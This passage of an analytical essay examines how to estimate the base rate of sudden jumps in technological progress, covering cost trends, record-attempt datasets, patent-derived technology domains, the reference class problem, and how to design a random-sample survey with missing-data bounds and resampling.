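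This is evidence against frequent jumps in the cost of mass-produced goods, but it is weaker evidence against rare ones, because the 53 records total only about 1,000 years of data. At 0.13% a year, the minimum rate for AI Impacts' trends since 1800, the expected number of large robust jumps in that time would be 1.3, and there would be a 27% chance of seeing none.

For many of these technologies, a large jump would also require an implausibly big change. The cost of PVC fell by about 7% a year. To reach a level just over ten years early, it would have to drop by more than half in one year, and to reach a level a hundred years early, it would have to drop more than a thousandfold. The typical yearly shock for PVC was about 6%, so even the smaller drop would be nearly 12 times as large.

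In the longer of the two aluminium data series, by contrast, the cost fell by only about 2% a year, and the typical shock was 8%. A 20% drop in one year would be enough for a ten-year jump. If the shocks follow a bell curve, a drop that large has a 0.6% chance in any given year. It would count as progress beyond the old record only if the cost had been at its lowest level beforehand, but it wouldn't require a breakthrough. Slow, noisy trends can therefore produce small jumps by chance more often than AI Impacts' averaged rate for large, robust jumps.

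The test for significant improvement therefore matters. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because they found no significant fall in cost. These included crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Measuring jumps in years is least reliable for such trends. If a cost has barely fallen in decades, a sudden drop can equal centuries of progress at the past rate, and if it has not fallen at all, the jump cannot be measured in years.

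Removing flat trends therefore has opposite effects in the two studies. It raises the rate of advances in electronic components, because an advance is defined as a fixed ratio, which flat trends rarely reach. It would probably lower the rate of jumps found among the 53 costs, because even a small improvement can put a slow trend years ahead. Anyone who borrows a list has to check how its filters interact with their definition of a jump.

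An older study suggests otherwise. M'Hamdi and Jeong report that Sood and Tellis found in 2005 that the performance of 14 technologies from four markets rose in steps, with little improvement between them. These steps aren't necessarily jumps, however, because each may only return performance to its old trend.

### Records counted by attempt

All of these lists leave out most failures. A cost series shows the price that producers reached, but not the experiments that failed. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) assembles nine datasets that include unsuccessful attempts, with about 6,700 tasks and 6.8 million attempts in total. The datasets cover superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks, biomedical challenges, three kinds of programming contest, Formula 1 lap speeds, and a laboratory experiment in which people took turns improving a wheel.

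In several of these fields the researchers could use a large existing archive, such as 2,067 contests on the data science site Kaggle. This is about as close as anyone has come to a list of cases that weren't chosen for being dramatic. But over half the tasks are protein structures, and 85% of the attempts come from Kaggle, so a pooled rate would mainly describe those two sources.

Yin and Wang put the attempts at each task in order and marked as a record every attempt that beat the previous best, however slightly. They found that records come in bursts, with long stretches of failure between them. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer it tended to wait for the next.

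They also compared the number of records with the predictions of two simple models. The first treats every attempt as an independent draw from the same distribution, so the hundredth attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and a thousand attempts would produce only seven or eight records. The second gives every attempt the same chance of beating the record, so the number of records grows in proportion to the number of attempts. In all nine datasets, the actual number of records fell between the two predictions.

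These results do not give a rate of jumps, because the researchers counted attempts rather than years and included records of any size. A thousand attempts might take a weekend on Kaggle and decades in another field. Bursts of records can also occur without big leaps. In Yin and Wang's model, people sometimes try a completely new solution and sometimes improve one component of the best existing one. Most new records come from the small improvements, which cluster because each success opens up another component to work on.

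Their way of dividing tasks could remove a known jump. They split superconductors into 33 families by chemical formula, whereas AI Impacts tracked a single record, the highest superconducting temperature of any material. When a new family overtakes the old ones, that overall record can jump, but the first material in the new family has no earlier trend within its family to compare it with.

The bursts do make a jump rate more uncertain. If records were independent, the variance in their number would be no larger than the average number. Yin and Wang find that the variance grows roughly with the square of the average. When the average rises tenfold, the typical deviation from it therefore also rises about tenfold, compared with about threefold if records were independent.

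If jumps cluster in the same way, the interval of 0.06% to 0.21% for Sempere's technologies is too narrow, and a constant yearly chance is the wrong model. A technology that has gone a long time without a jump would be less likely than average to have one next year. Whether jumps cluster is still an open question. M'Hamdi and Jeong tested the timing of advances in electronic components. Some patterns differed from chance at first, but none clearly did after M'Hamdi and Jeong adjusted for slow changes in the overall rate.

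## Whether a principled count of all trends exists

Wikipedia's list of technologies is short, and the other lists each cover one area, such as electronic components or bulk chemicals. Estimating the rate of jumps across all technology would require a complete list. The most ambitious attempt at one, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), divides 5.08 million US patents into 1,757 technology domains. Its purpose was to estimate how fast every technology improves, but a survey of jumps could also use its list of domains as the population.

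### Dividing five million patents into technologies

The patents date from January 1976 to June 2015. Until 2015 the US patent office filed each one under two classifications, its own and an international one. Most patents belong to several classes in each. The researchers reasoned that patents in the same American class and the same international class probably serve one function by means of one body of knowledge, which is the definition of a domain. They then worked in four steps:

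1. They crossed 438 American classes with 648 international ones and looked up which patents each of the 283,824 pairs had in common. More than half the pairs had none.
2. They discarded every pair with a smaller overlap than chance alone would produce, because a clerical error could explain it.
3. They assigned each patent that fell into several overlaps to the largest of them, so that no patent counted twice.
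4. They kept the overlaps with at least 100 patents and called these domains.

The second step uses a simple formula:

expected overlap = patents in class A × patents in class B ÷ all patents

The class for image projectors has 9,282 patents and the class for switchboards and substations has 5,147. If the two were unrelated, about 9.4 patents would belong to both. Only two do, so the pair is not a domain. The American and international classes on combustion engines would share 432 patents if they were unrelated, but they share 20,575.

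The third step favours large domains. The engine domain lost fewer than 150 patents to other overlaps, while the domain for scanning-probe instruments, which examine surfaces with a very fine tip, shrank from 2,946 patents to 568.

This method has a good claim to be principled because patent examiners built both classifications for their own work, without thinking about jumps, and anyone with the same files can repeat the division. When two of the researchers read sample patents and separately described the largest, fastest and slowest domains, their descriptions readily matched in about 90% of cases.

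Singh and colleagues also tested whether the domains were just random groups of patents. They scored each patent by how central it is in the network of patent citations. They argue that the average scores of random groups would follow a bell curve, and the domains' averages don't. This is limited evidence, because random groups of very different sizes wouldn't produce an exact bell curve either. But the domains' averages are also lopsided, which is harder to explain by chance.

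### One list, five counts

Singh and colleagues set the minimum overlap at 100 patents, both for efficiency and because that seemed a reasonable size for a coherent technology. They also report the number of overlaps of other sizes, which shows how the count changes with the cut-off.

Suppose that the 40 largest domains had jumped and no others:

| Smallest domain included | Number of domains | Share of domains that jumped | Share of patents in domains that jumped |
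|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 patents | 114 | 35% | 63% |
| 1,000 patents | 604 | 7% | 40% |
| 100 patents | 1,757 | 2.3% | 36% |
| 10 patents | 4,742 | 0.8% | 36% |
| 1 patent | 13,142 | 0.3% | 36% |

The estimated rate of jumps for the same history is 35% or 0.3%, depending on how many patents a technology needs to be counted. Few people would defend the cut-off in the bottom row, which includes 8,400 technologies with fewer than ten patents each. But it is hard to justify requiring 100 patents rather than 1,000, and that choice alone changes the rate by a factor of three.

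The range is so wide because the example puts every jump in a large domain. If domains of all sizes were equally likely to jump, the cut-off would make no difference. Large domains probably do jump more often, because they contain more trends and because a breakthrough attracts inventors, who then file more patents. Suppose that 35% of the domains in the top row had jumped, and 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% of the domains added at each successive lower cut-off. The overall share would then vary less than in the example, but it would still fall by a factor of seven, from 35% to 5%, as the cut-off fell from 10,000 patents to one.

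Weighting each domain by its number of patents makes the rate much steadier. The 604 domains with at least 1,000 patents hold about 90% of all patents, so adding thousands of tiny domains barely changes the weighted rate. In the table, the weighted rate falls from 63% to 36%, mostly at the first change of cut-off. In the milder example, it falls only from 35% to 27%.

However, the weighted rate depends heavily on a few very large domains. The largest, semiconductor devices, has 233,828 patents and counts as much as 2,338 domains of 100 patents each. If the 40 domains that jumped had been the smallest of the 1,757 instead of the largest, the unweighted rate would still be 2.3%, but the weighted rate would be less than 0.1%.

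The number of domains also depends on how finely the examiners divided each field. "Bio-affecting pharmaceuticals" has 118,270 patents and the domain for clothes hangers and similar devices has 192, but each counts as one domain. A survey that weighted domains equally would give a breakthrough antibiotic the same weight as a breakthrough hanger. Video distribution has one domain for delivering content and another for delivering information. The second has exactly 100 patents and would have dropped off the list with one fewer.

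Singh and colleagues used the patent office's revised classifications. They note that using each patent's classes at the time of grant would give a slightly different number of domains with slightly different contents.

### A list of technologies without a record of jumps

Even if everyone accepted the 1,757 domains, nobody could look up which of them had jumped. Researchers have measured performance over long periods in only a little over 30 domains, which account for less than 15% of the patents. In some large fields, including software and clinical medicine, such measurements have rarely existed.

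For the other domains, Singh and colleagues predicted the rate of improvement from the patents. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it. In the 30 domains with suitable measurements, those with more central patents had improved faster. The researchers fitted an equation to this relationship and used it to predict a rate for each of the 1,757 domains. They assume that performance follows:

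performance after t years = starting performance × e^(k × t)

Here k is the domain's constant rate of improvement. Because the equation allows only one k for the whole period, it can't describe a jump. A domain that improved steadily and a domain that stood still until one large advance would get the same k if their patents were equally central.

The exponential trends in earlier studies support this assumption, but curves generated by a model can't show how often technologies depart from such trends.

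The predicted rates also differ somewhat between accounts of the research. In the paper, they range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for network management. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* covers the same number of domains but gives a range of 2% to 216%, with a different domain at the top.

The predictions do show that the size of a ten-year advance varies greatly between domains. More than 60% of the domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, a rate that gives slightly more than a threefold improvement in ten years. Hammocks and other camping equipment improve by about 3.4% a year, or only 40% in ten years, while network management improves by a factor of well over 100,000 in the same time. A survey that measured advances in every domain in years of progress could therefore find more jumps in camping equipment than in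 software.

The patent domains would also hide jumps like the one from ships to aircraft. Magnetic, optical and solid-state data storage are three separate domains, with predicted rates of 20%, 46% and 41% a year. If a person replaces a magnetic disk with solid-state memory, any sudden gain in speed would appear in neither domain's trend. Merging the three domains would make the gain visible, but researchers would then be relying on their own judgement about which technologies serve the same purpose, rather than on the examiners' divisions.

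The list leaves out some technologies. Since 1946, American law has barred patents on inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons, so these weapons, which produced the largest jump in AI Impacts' survey, could not have had a domain of their own. Nine of the survey's ten events with large robust jumps also happened before 1976, earlier than the period the patents cover. Only the superconductor of 1987 falls within that period.

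Finally, one domain can have several performance metrics, each with its own trend. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that these metrics improve at about the same rate over the long term. If so, the choice of metric matters little for estimating that rate. It can still affect the number of jumps, because one metric can rise smoothly over forty years while another makes most of the same total gain in a single year. Turning the list of domains into a list of trends would require choosing metrics for each domain, and no classification of patents determines how many to choose.

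### Choosing which trends to compare with

Even a complete list of trends would not settle which ones to compare a particular technology with. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The English logician John Venn, who first published *The Logic of Chance* in 1866, gave an imaginary example. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen who move to Madeira suffer for it, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who move there benefit. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. It seems that he should stay at home if we class him with Englishmen and go if we class him with people who have tuberculosis, and both statistics can be correct.

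In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith, that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis who had gone to Madeira, if there were enough of them.

The rule is difficult to apply to technology because narrow classes soon contain too few trends for reliable statistics. Suppose somebody wants to know how likely a new record for ship size is to contain a jump of any kind. In AI Impacts' survey, 53% of all trends contained one. The share was 81% among product features, which include ship size, and all four trends for ship size itself had a jump. But the figure for this narrowest class also depends most on the method. Extending the records for Royal Navy warships as hyperbolas removes the jumps from two of the four trends, which lowers the figure from 100% to 50%.

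Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* that treating probability as a personal degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't solve the problem. If a person's beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, there is no reference class problem, but there is also no reason to put the chance of a jump at 1% rather than 50%. Any rule for which beliefs are reasonable has to specify what evidence they should rest on, and that again requires choosing a reference class.

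Hájek concludes that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. On this view, 53%, 81% and 100% don't conflict, because each is conditional on something different, and a jump has no unconditional probability. This explains what the figures mean, but anyone who has to act still needs to decide which one to use.

### What carries over from people to trends

Venn's reference class problem applies fully to technologies, since each belongs to many classes with different rates of jumps. Trends are also harder to count than people. Venn can count the members of a class of people once he has chosen it, but someone who has chosen the class of ship sizes still has to decide whether length, tonnage and displacement are three trends or three ways of measuring one.

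A closer parallel is the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes showed in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) how this can lead to contradictions. If somebody knows nothing about the size or population of any country, the principle implies that a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, as likely in Ireland as in France, and as likely in the British Isles as in France. These can't all be true, because the British Isles contain both Great Britain and Ireland.

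Picking a technology "at random" raises the same difficulty, because someone must decide what the entries on the list are before each can be given an equal chance. If the list contains printing and data storage, the probability of picking storage is one half, but it rises to three quarters if the three domains for data storage are listed separately.

Keynes was writing about cases where we know nothing that favors one possibility over another, but a survey provides data. If researchers measured all 1,757 patent domains by one fixed method, the share that had jumped would be a definite number, which they could state without the principle of indifference. They would need a similar assumption only to apply the result to a new technology, by treating it as a random draw from the list.

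Measuring jumps in years also removes one kind of arbitrariness. Suppose ships of one shape become 1% longer every year, and then a new ship is 50% longer than the last. That is about 41 years of progress. Measured by volume, the ships grow about 3% a year and the new ship is 3.4 times as large as the last, which is also about 41 years of progress. For exponential trends, researchers therefore find the same size of jump whether they record length, area or volume, as long as the shape stays the same. Recording all three as separate trends still changes the number of jumps.

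There are repeatable counts of technologies, and the patent domains are the best example, but other reasonable counts exist. There is no good candidate for a count of all trends, because people can define similar metrics without limit. The remaining options are to restrict the count, replace it or do without it.

### Letting the question define the population

The most direct way to restrict the set of trends is to ask what the rate is for. A planner who wants to know whether safeguards tested on one AI model will suit the next doesn't need a rate that covers hangers. The planner might count only measures that many well-funded teams were already trying to improve, which is close to the class that Google DeepMind uses in its argument. A historian of engineering might want every record that people at the time competed for. AI Impacts took a step in this direction when it limited its claim about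 rare jumps to "natural and desirable metrics".

This deals with the reference class problem as Hájek's view suggests, by stating the condition openly. It also removes many of the contrived metrics, since nobody asks about them. Several populations will often fit a question equally well. That does little harm if they give similar rates, and if they don't, the reader learns that the answer depends on the choice of population. The greater danger is that a researcher who already knows where the jumps are will choose the population that gives the expected answer.

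A commenter on Sempere's estimate from 50 Wikipedia technologies suggested that people who worry about sudden shifts of power could count a jump on any strategically significant dimension of a technology. The commenter's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It may not have been a jump in *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but it could still have been one in reasoning or in writing code. The commenter thought it probably wasn't a jump on any important dimension.

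This criterion limits the number of metrics by importance, but it also gives each technology several chances to jump. The resulting rate would be per technology and couldn't be compared with a rate per trend.

The difficult part is deciding in advance which dimensions are strategic. People often recognise a dimension's importance because something jumped on it. A list of strategic metrics drawn up afterwards would therefore contain too many jumps, for the same reason that a list of suspected cases does.

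### Counting events or progress

Counting events, as Grace prefers, almost entirely avoids the problem of related trends, and counting them per calendar year requires no list of technologies. The survey includes nine events with large robust jumps between 1800 and 2019. If such events arrive independently at that constant rate, there is about a 34% chance of at least one somewhere in the world in any decade.

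The true figure is higher if the survey missed some. This may be the most useful number available to a government that has to cope with whichever technology jumps next.

It is much less useful to somebody interested in one technology, because the denominator comes back. If the nine events were spread evenly over 114 technologies, each technology would have about a 3.5% chance of one per century. With 1,757 technologies it would be 0.2%, and with 13,142 it would be 0.03%. (This only illustrates the arithmetic, since the patent domains cover a later period than most of the events.)

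Another option is to measure the share of improvement that came in jumps. In the survey, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of improvement on average. For a single trend, this share has a natural denominator, which is all the progress between the first and last records. Centuries without progress don't change that total, and neither does splitting a gradual improvement into more data points.

Researchers can't add metres of bridge to degrees of superconducting temperature, so to combine trends they have to average the share of each trend's progress that came in jumps. That average depends on which trends they include. Adding near-copies of the explosives trend would raise it above 14%, just as it would raise the share of trends with a jump. Also, somebody who knows that 14% of progress comes in jumps still can't tell whether to expect one in the next ten years.

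### Weighting by importance

Weights can solve the problem of near-copies in principle. If explosives have a weight of one and someone splits them into ten trends with a tenth of the weight each, the overall rate of jumps stays the same, provided that all ten trends jumped or all stayed smooth. The same holds for any number of pieces whose weights add up to the weight of the original trend.

The weights could come from patents, research spending, sales or the number of people affected. Each can be measured independently of the list of trends, so a critic can check it. Patent data are the easiest to obtain for the 1,757 domains, and weighting by patents gave the steadier rates in the table above.

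Patent counts are a poor measure of importance. Atomic weapons, for example, would have a weight near zero. The counts also reflect how companies protect their inventions, and some industries file far more patents than others. If jumps attract inventors, domains that jumped will have large weights partly because they jumped, and the weighted rate will be too high. Using only the patents from before the jump would avoid this, but it would give very little weight to technologies that were small until their breakthrough.

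Weighting also changes which kinds of technology the rate describes. Singh and colleagues found little relationship between size and predicted rate of improvement across all 1,757 domains, but the very largest domains improve faster than usual. About 83% of all domains improve by less than 25% a year, compared with 54% (27) of the 50 largest. Those 50 hold 39% of the patents, so a weighted survey would mostly cover technologies in which ten years of progress is a large improvement.

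No choice of weights is neutral. Someone concerned about war would weight explosives heavily, while someone concerned about household budgets would hardly weight them at all. Weighting therefore works best with a stated question, which at least gives a reason to choose one set of weights over another.

### Giving up on a general rate

Another commenter on Sempere's estimate thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress "almost completely useless for AI risk". The commenter argued that somebody with enough archival research, hindsight and choice of variables can make almost any development look continuous, and that even the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic follow a smooth line on some graph. A trend that a few specialists watched for years doesn't help much if they didn't know what it would lead to.

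The commenter suggested asking whether the effects were abrupt from the perspective of other large groups and their decision-making. European ships may have improved gradually, but the Aztecs didn't see the intermediate models. The intercontinental missile is a similar case by Grace's account, since rocket speeds gave some warning of it but the transatlantic record gave none. On this view, the same advance can be smooth for one observer and a jump for another, so a single rate of jumps for both would be misleading.

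Sempere replied that he hadn't been trying to make anything look continuous. He had rated radar as a big jump even though it went through several improved versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast. He added that radar affected German decisions, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it. He argued that even if he had explained some jumps away, the remaining 12 out of 50 would be a lower bound.

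His reply shows that the category isn't empty, because he could use it to distinguish radar from condoms without hiding the intermediate steps. The claim about a lower bound is weaker, because it holds only if all 12 were big jumps, and he had suspected that someone with his interests would see too many. The bound also applies only to those 50 entries, which may not represent technology in general. He didn't dispute that what matters may be how abrupt a change seems to the people it affects.

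Giving up on a general rate is most reasonable for someone with good evidence about the particular case, but even strong evidence doesn't make the starting rate irrelevant. Suppose the evidence is a hundred times as likely to appear if a jump is coming as if it isn't. Someone who started from a historical rate of 1% should then put the probability of a jump at about 50%, and someone who started from 10% should put it at about 92%. With weaker evidence, the starting rate matters more in relative terms. If the evidence were only three times as likely under a jump, the two probabilities would be about 3% and 25%. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the evidence on sudden improvements in AI highly limited, so people who reason about AI in this way can't yet ignore the starting rate.

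## Designing a survey whose rate can be defended

The AI Impacts team would have preferred a random sample of trends to a brainstormed one, because a random sample would have let them say much more about the probability of jumps. Nobody seems to have published such a sample since. The team's follow-up post, *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, again relied on technologies that people had brought to the team's attention. A commenter objected that the sample left out computers, guns and mobile phones, which had developed without jumps, and the post's author called the objection "basically right".

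The closest later attempt is M'Hamdi and Jeong's study of electronic components. They chose most of their cases by written rules, such as requiring at least 1,000 product records in a category, so someone else with the same catalogues could repeat the selection. But the rules excluded properties that had hardly changed, and the researchers chose no cases at random.

Designing a better survey mostly means making a few decisions in the right order. To illustrate, suppose researchers draw 50 technologies, find usable data on 20, and find a large jump in 3 of those 20. The obvious rate is 15%.

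### From the question to the draw

The researchers should first write down the question, because every later choice depends on it. Here they ask what share of technologies had a large jump between 1920 and 2019 on at least one of two performance metrics. Writing this down sets the threshold and the period before anyone looks at the records.

If the list includes fast-moving technologies, a threshold measured in years can miss very large jumps. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* imagined a secret AI project costing $1 trillion at a time when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. The project would be ten thousand times as expensive, but the commenter calculated that, at the rate AI projects were then growing, it would be slightly less than four years early. AI Impacts would not count that as even a small jump. Researchers studying sudden shifts of power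 might want a threshold in ratios as well as one in years.

Next they choose the unit. Trends are the natural unit for forecasting a single metric, while areas are better for asking whether anything in a field will jump. Nobody can draw events at random, because no list of them exists until somebody has found the jumps. The practical solution is to draw technologies, treat each one as an area, measure the same number of trends in each, and count the events at the end.

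The researchers then state which list they will sample from and save a dated copy. Patent domains would work for recent decades, but a survey starting in 1920 needs an older source. Before the draw, they remove duplicates, since a technology listed twice has twice the chance of selection, and entries that can't have a performance record, such as perpetual motion machines. If they did this after the draw, they could use the same rules to drop inconvenient cases.

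Suppose the cleaned list has 1,000 technologies, 400 large fields and 600 small ones. A simple random draw of 50 might include very few large fields. The researchers therefore draw at random within each group, or *stratum*, taking 20 large fields and 30 small ones. Every technology has a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so the inclusion ratio is 1 by design. If they wanted to study large fields more closely, they could draw more of them and give each one less weight in the overall rate.

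A technology without data stays in the sample. Replacing it would make the survey look complete but bias the sample toward technologies with good records.

### Fixing the rules before seeing the data

A researcher who is free to choose the metric and the period can make almost any history look smooth or abrupt. The starting date may also be open to choice. Another commenter on the AI Impacts follow-up pointed out that the start of the steam engine could be dated to Thomas Newcomen's engine or to various steam-powered devices in antiquity.

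The researchers should therefore choose the metrics and the period before they collect any historical data. They might use the first two performance metrics that an engineering handbook lists for each technology. An old handbook is better than a new one, if one exists, since a modern author may include a metric only because it showed a jump. Using two metrics for every technology also prevents a well-studied technology from having ten chances to show a jump while an obscure one has only one.

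A survey plan also needs rules for the calculations. AI Impacts varied its methods somewhat between 2015 and 2019, and only in 2019 tried to make them consistent across all the case studies. A new plan could reuse some of its rules unchanged, such as leaning towards treating a curve as exponential in ambiguous cases.

Other rules should be tested for how much they affect the results. If sources put a value somewhere between 10 and 12, AI Impacts generally recorded 10, the best value it was confident of, and sometimes noted when 12 would make a difference. If the trend rises by 0.1 a year and the next record is 14, the increase equals 40 years of progress from 10 but only 20 years from 12. The plan can require both calculations whenever a value is uncertain.

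The survey should also name one main threshold and a few alternatives in advance. In their 29 hand-picked capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong counted 63 runs of advances when they defined an advance as a 1.26-fold improvement, but only 18 when they defined it as an improvement of about 2.5-fold. A researcher who chose between those thresholds after seeing the counts could report more than three times as many runs by picking the lower one.

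### Judging jumps without knowing where a case came from

Anyone who knows a chart shows explosives will expect a jump in 1945. So in a new survey, the people who judge the charts, or *coders*, should see them without names or units, and with the dates shifted by a random number of years. At least two coders should judge each chart separately, and the researchers should publish how often the coders agreed.

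The researchers can also mix in some trends that people suggested because they suspected a jump. If the coders don't know which trends these are, they can't look harder for jumps in them. The survey's rate would exclude these trends, but comparing them with the randomly chosen ones would give the first direct measurement of the inclusion ratio.

An AI Impacts researcher who commented on Sempere's estimate liked the idea of several people running similar investigations to see whether their results converge, and suggested spot checks. Both are useful, but coders who work from the same list of suspected jumps could agree perfectly and still report a rate that is far too high.

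### The technologies without data

In the example, 30 of the 50 technologies have no usable data. If none of them had a large jump, the share among all 50 would be 3 in 50, or 6%. If all of them did, it would be 33 in 50, or 66%. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) gives the general formula for election polls in which some people don't respond:

lowest share = rate among measured cases × share measured = 15% × 40% = 6%
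highest share = lowest share + share not measured = 6% + 60% = 66%

The gap between the two bounds equals the share of cases without data. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that bounds of this kind are the narrowest possible without further information or assumptions. They can still be wide. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used them for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often so conservative. The economist Charles Manski developed the approach further from 1989 onwards.

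Reporting 15% means dropping the 30 unmeasured technologies, which assumes they jumped as often as the other 20. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that this kind of assumption produces a single figure but may make that figure much less credible. Survey designers usually make a similar assumption about people who don't respond, and *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls it implausible for voluntary surveys.

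For technologies, this assumption could be wrong in either direction, since either the abrupt ones or the steady ones may have better records. A weaker assumption is that the unmeasured technologies jumped between half and twice as often as the measured ones. The share of all 50 technologies that jumped would then be between 10.5% and 24%.

Further evidence can narrow the range without such an assumption, and sometimes a few old records are enough to rule out a large jump. If all the progress between two records would have taken less than a hundred years at the old rate, no single step between them can have been a large jump, so the values in between aren't needed. Ruling out large jumps in ten of the 30 technologies this way would lower the upper limit from 66% to 46%.

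Partial records can also confirm a jump. AI Impacts had no complete record of the world's largest ships, but the largest ship must always have been at least as big as the largest Royal Navy warship. Grace adds that the two were close in size three years before the *Great Eastern*. The world record therefore can't have been rising much faster than the warship record, so using warships for comparison probably didn't exaggerate the jump much.

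The reasons for missing data matter too. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to HIV tests in Malawi, where some results were missing only because of carelessness in data collection. Suppose the technology survey's researchers worked through the 50 cases in random order and ran out of time before reaching 12. Leaving those 12 out introduces no bias, because they are a random part of the draw. Among the remaining 38, between 3 and 21 had a large jump, so the range narrows to 8–55%.

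The most effective approach is probably to choose ten of the 30 at random and spend whatever it takes to measure them. If the researchers measure all ten and find one large jump, they can be 95% confident that the 30 contain between 1 and 11, which narrows the range for the whole draw from 6–66% to 8–28%. This only works if they measure all ten, because giving up on the hardest ones would bring back the original problem.

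### How many technologies to measure

For a random sample of independent cases with no missing data, the usual formula is:

cases needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the expected rate and e is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence. For a 10% rate and a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138 cases.

A survey that finds no jumps in 50 technologies is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%, because a rate of 5.8% would leave a 5% chance of finding none (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Dividing three by the number of cases approximates this upper limit.

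| What the researchers want | Independent cases to measure |
|---|---|
| A margin of five points around a 10% rate | About 138 |
| A margin of two points around a 10% rate | About 864 |
| A margin of five points around a 30% rate | About 323 |
| To rule out a rate above 6%, if no case has a jump | About 50 |
| To rule out a rate above 1%, if no case has a jump | About 300 |

With usable data on only 40% of technologies, the researchers would have to sample about 345 to measure 138. They still wouldn't have a margin of error of five points, because any number of the unmeasured 60% could have had jumps.

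A formula that Jeff Dominitz and Manski derived in 2017, quoted in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, shows how little a larger draw helps. It applies when somebody reports the midpoint of the range, which is 36% in the example:

worst-case mean squared error = ¼ × [(share measured)² ÷ number measured + (share not measured)²]

The square root of this is the typical error in the worst case, about 30 percentage points in the example. Drawing 500 technologies instead of 50, again with data on 40%, would reduce it by less than half a point. Finding data on another 20 of the original 50 would reduce it to about 12 points. Most of the budget should therefore go to searching archives and old trade journals until few technologies lack data, and only then to a larger sample.

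The researchers also can't reach 138 cases by counting each year as a separate case. Twenty technologies followed for a century provide 2,000 years of observation, but Yin and Wang found that new records cluster in time, so neighbouring years are not independent.

### Resampling related trends

The researchers measured two trends in each of the 20 technologies. Suppose 4 of the 40 trends had a large jump. Two of these trends belong to the same technology, and the other two each belong to a different one.

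One way to calculate the uncertainty is *resampling*. A computer draws 40 trends at random from the 40 measured ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the share that jumped. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which here runs from 2.5% to 20%.

Resampling individual trends treats the two trends in each technology as unrelated. Drawing 20 technologies instead, each with both its trends, keeps them together and widens the interval to 0–22.5%. The true rate can't be zero, since the researchers found jumps, but the interval reaches zero because only three technologies jumped and a resampled set often includes none of them. With so few jumps, the limits are only rough.

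Trends in different technologies can also be related, as when the same new alloy causes jumps in two of them. The researchers should put related technologies in one group and resample whole groups. They should define the groups before anyone looks for jumps, perhaps by shared materials or manufacturers. Grouping only the technologies that jumped together would make the smooth ones look more independent than they are.

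In AI Impacts' survey, four of the ten events with large robust jumps came from the three trends for speed across the Atlantic. Resampling all 38 trends separately gives the 32% rate a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. Resampling the 21 areas instead raises the standard error to about 9 points, and keeping the three transatlantic areas together raises it to about 10.

The groups have to be large enough to contain the related cases. M'Hamdi and Jeong cover 204 capabilities in only 95 product categories, and they note that resampling individual parts does not remove the connections between products from the same manufacturer.

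### A model results table

The researchers should publish the result for each unit and each population, with every denominator. The table below does this for the example, using only invented numbers. Each trend has a record for the full hundred years. The ranges cover the best and worst cases for the technologies without data.

| Unit | Large fields (20 drawn, 12 measured) | Small fields (30 drawn, 8 measured) | Whole list (50 drawn, 20 measured) |
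|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies with a large jump | 2 of 12 (17%); range 10–50% | 1 of 8 (13%); range 3–77% | 3 of 20 (15%); range 6–66% |
| Trends with a large jump | 3 of 24 (13%); range 8–48% | 1 of 16 (6%); range 2–75% | 4 of 40 (10%); range 4–64% |
| Large jumps per trend-year | 3 in 2,400 (0.13%) | 1 in 1,600 (0.06%) | 4 in 4,000 (0.10%) |
| Events found | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Large and small fields have similar rates in the first row, but the ranges show that the researchers know much less about small fields. The events for the two kinds of field add up to three rather than two because the new alloy caused a jump in both.

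The ranges apply only to the 50 technologies drawn. To estimate the rate for the full list of 1,000, the researchers also have to allow for chance in which 50 were drawn, which widens the range in the first row from 6–66% to about 2–78%. That range is disappointingly wide for a carefully designed survey, but measurements of only 20 of the 50 technologies can't support a narrower one.

Publishing all the counts also helps readers catch mistakes. A reader of *a prior for technological discontinuities* noticed that its three groups of technologies, given as 19, 23 and 18, added up to 60 instead of 50. The middle group should have been 13.

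### Signs that something went wrong

Several of these mistakes are visible in a published rate, even to someone who can't check the data:

- The rate supposedly covers all technologies, but there is no list. AI Impacts did this when it referred to an "extremely low base rate for all technologies".
- Nearly every case is famous. A random draw from a broad list should include plenty of technologies that few people have ever wondered about.
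- No case lacks data. Historical records are patchy, so the researchers probably dropped the difficult cases or replaced them.
- Technologies that jumped have more metrics than the others, or their records start shortly before the jump and stop soon after it. Somebody probably chose what to measure after finding the jump.
- The person who suggested a case also decided whether it had jumped.
- The threshold is an odd number, such as 85 years, and there are no results for any other.
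- The margin of error is based on the number of trends or years, although many of the trends come from the same few technologies.
- The researchers found no jumps in a few dozen cases and concluded that jumps almost never happen. Thirty cases without a jump are still compatible with a rate of nearly 10%.
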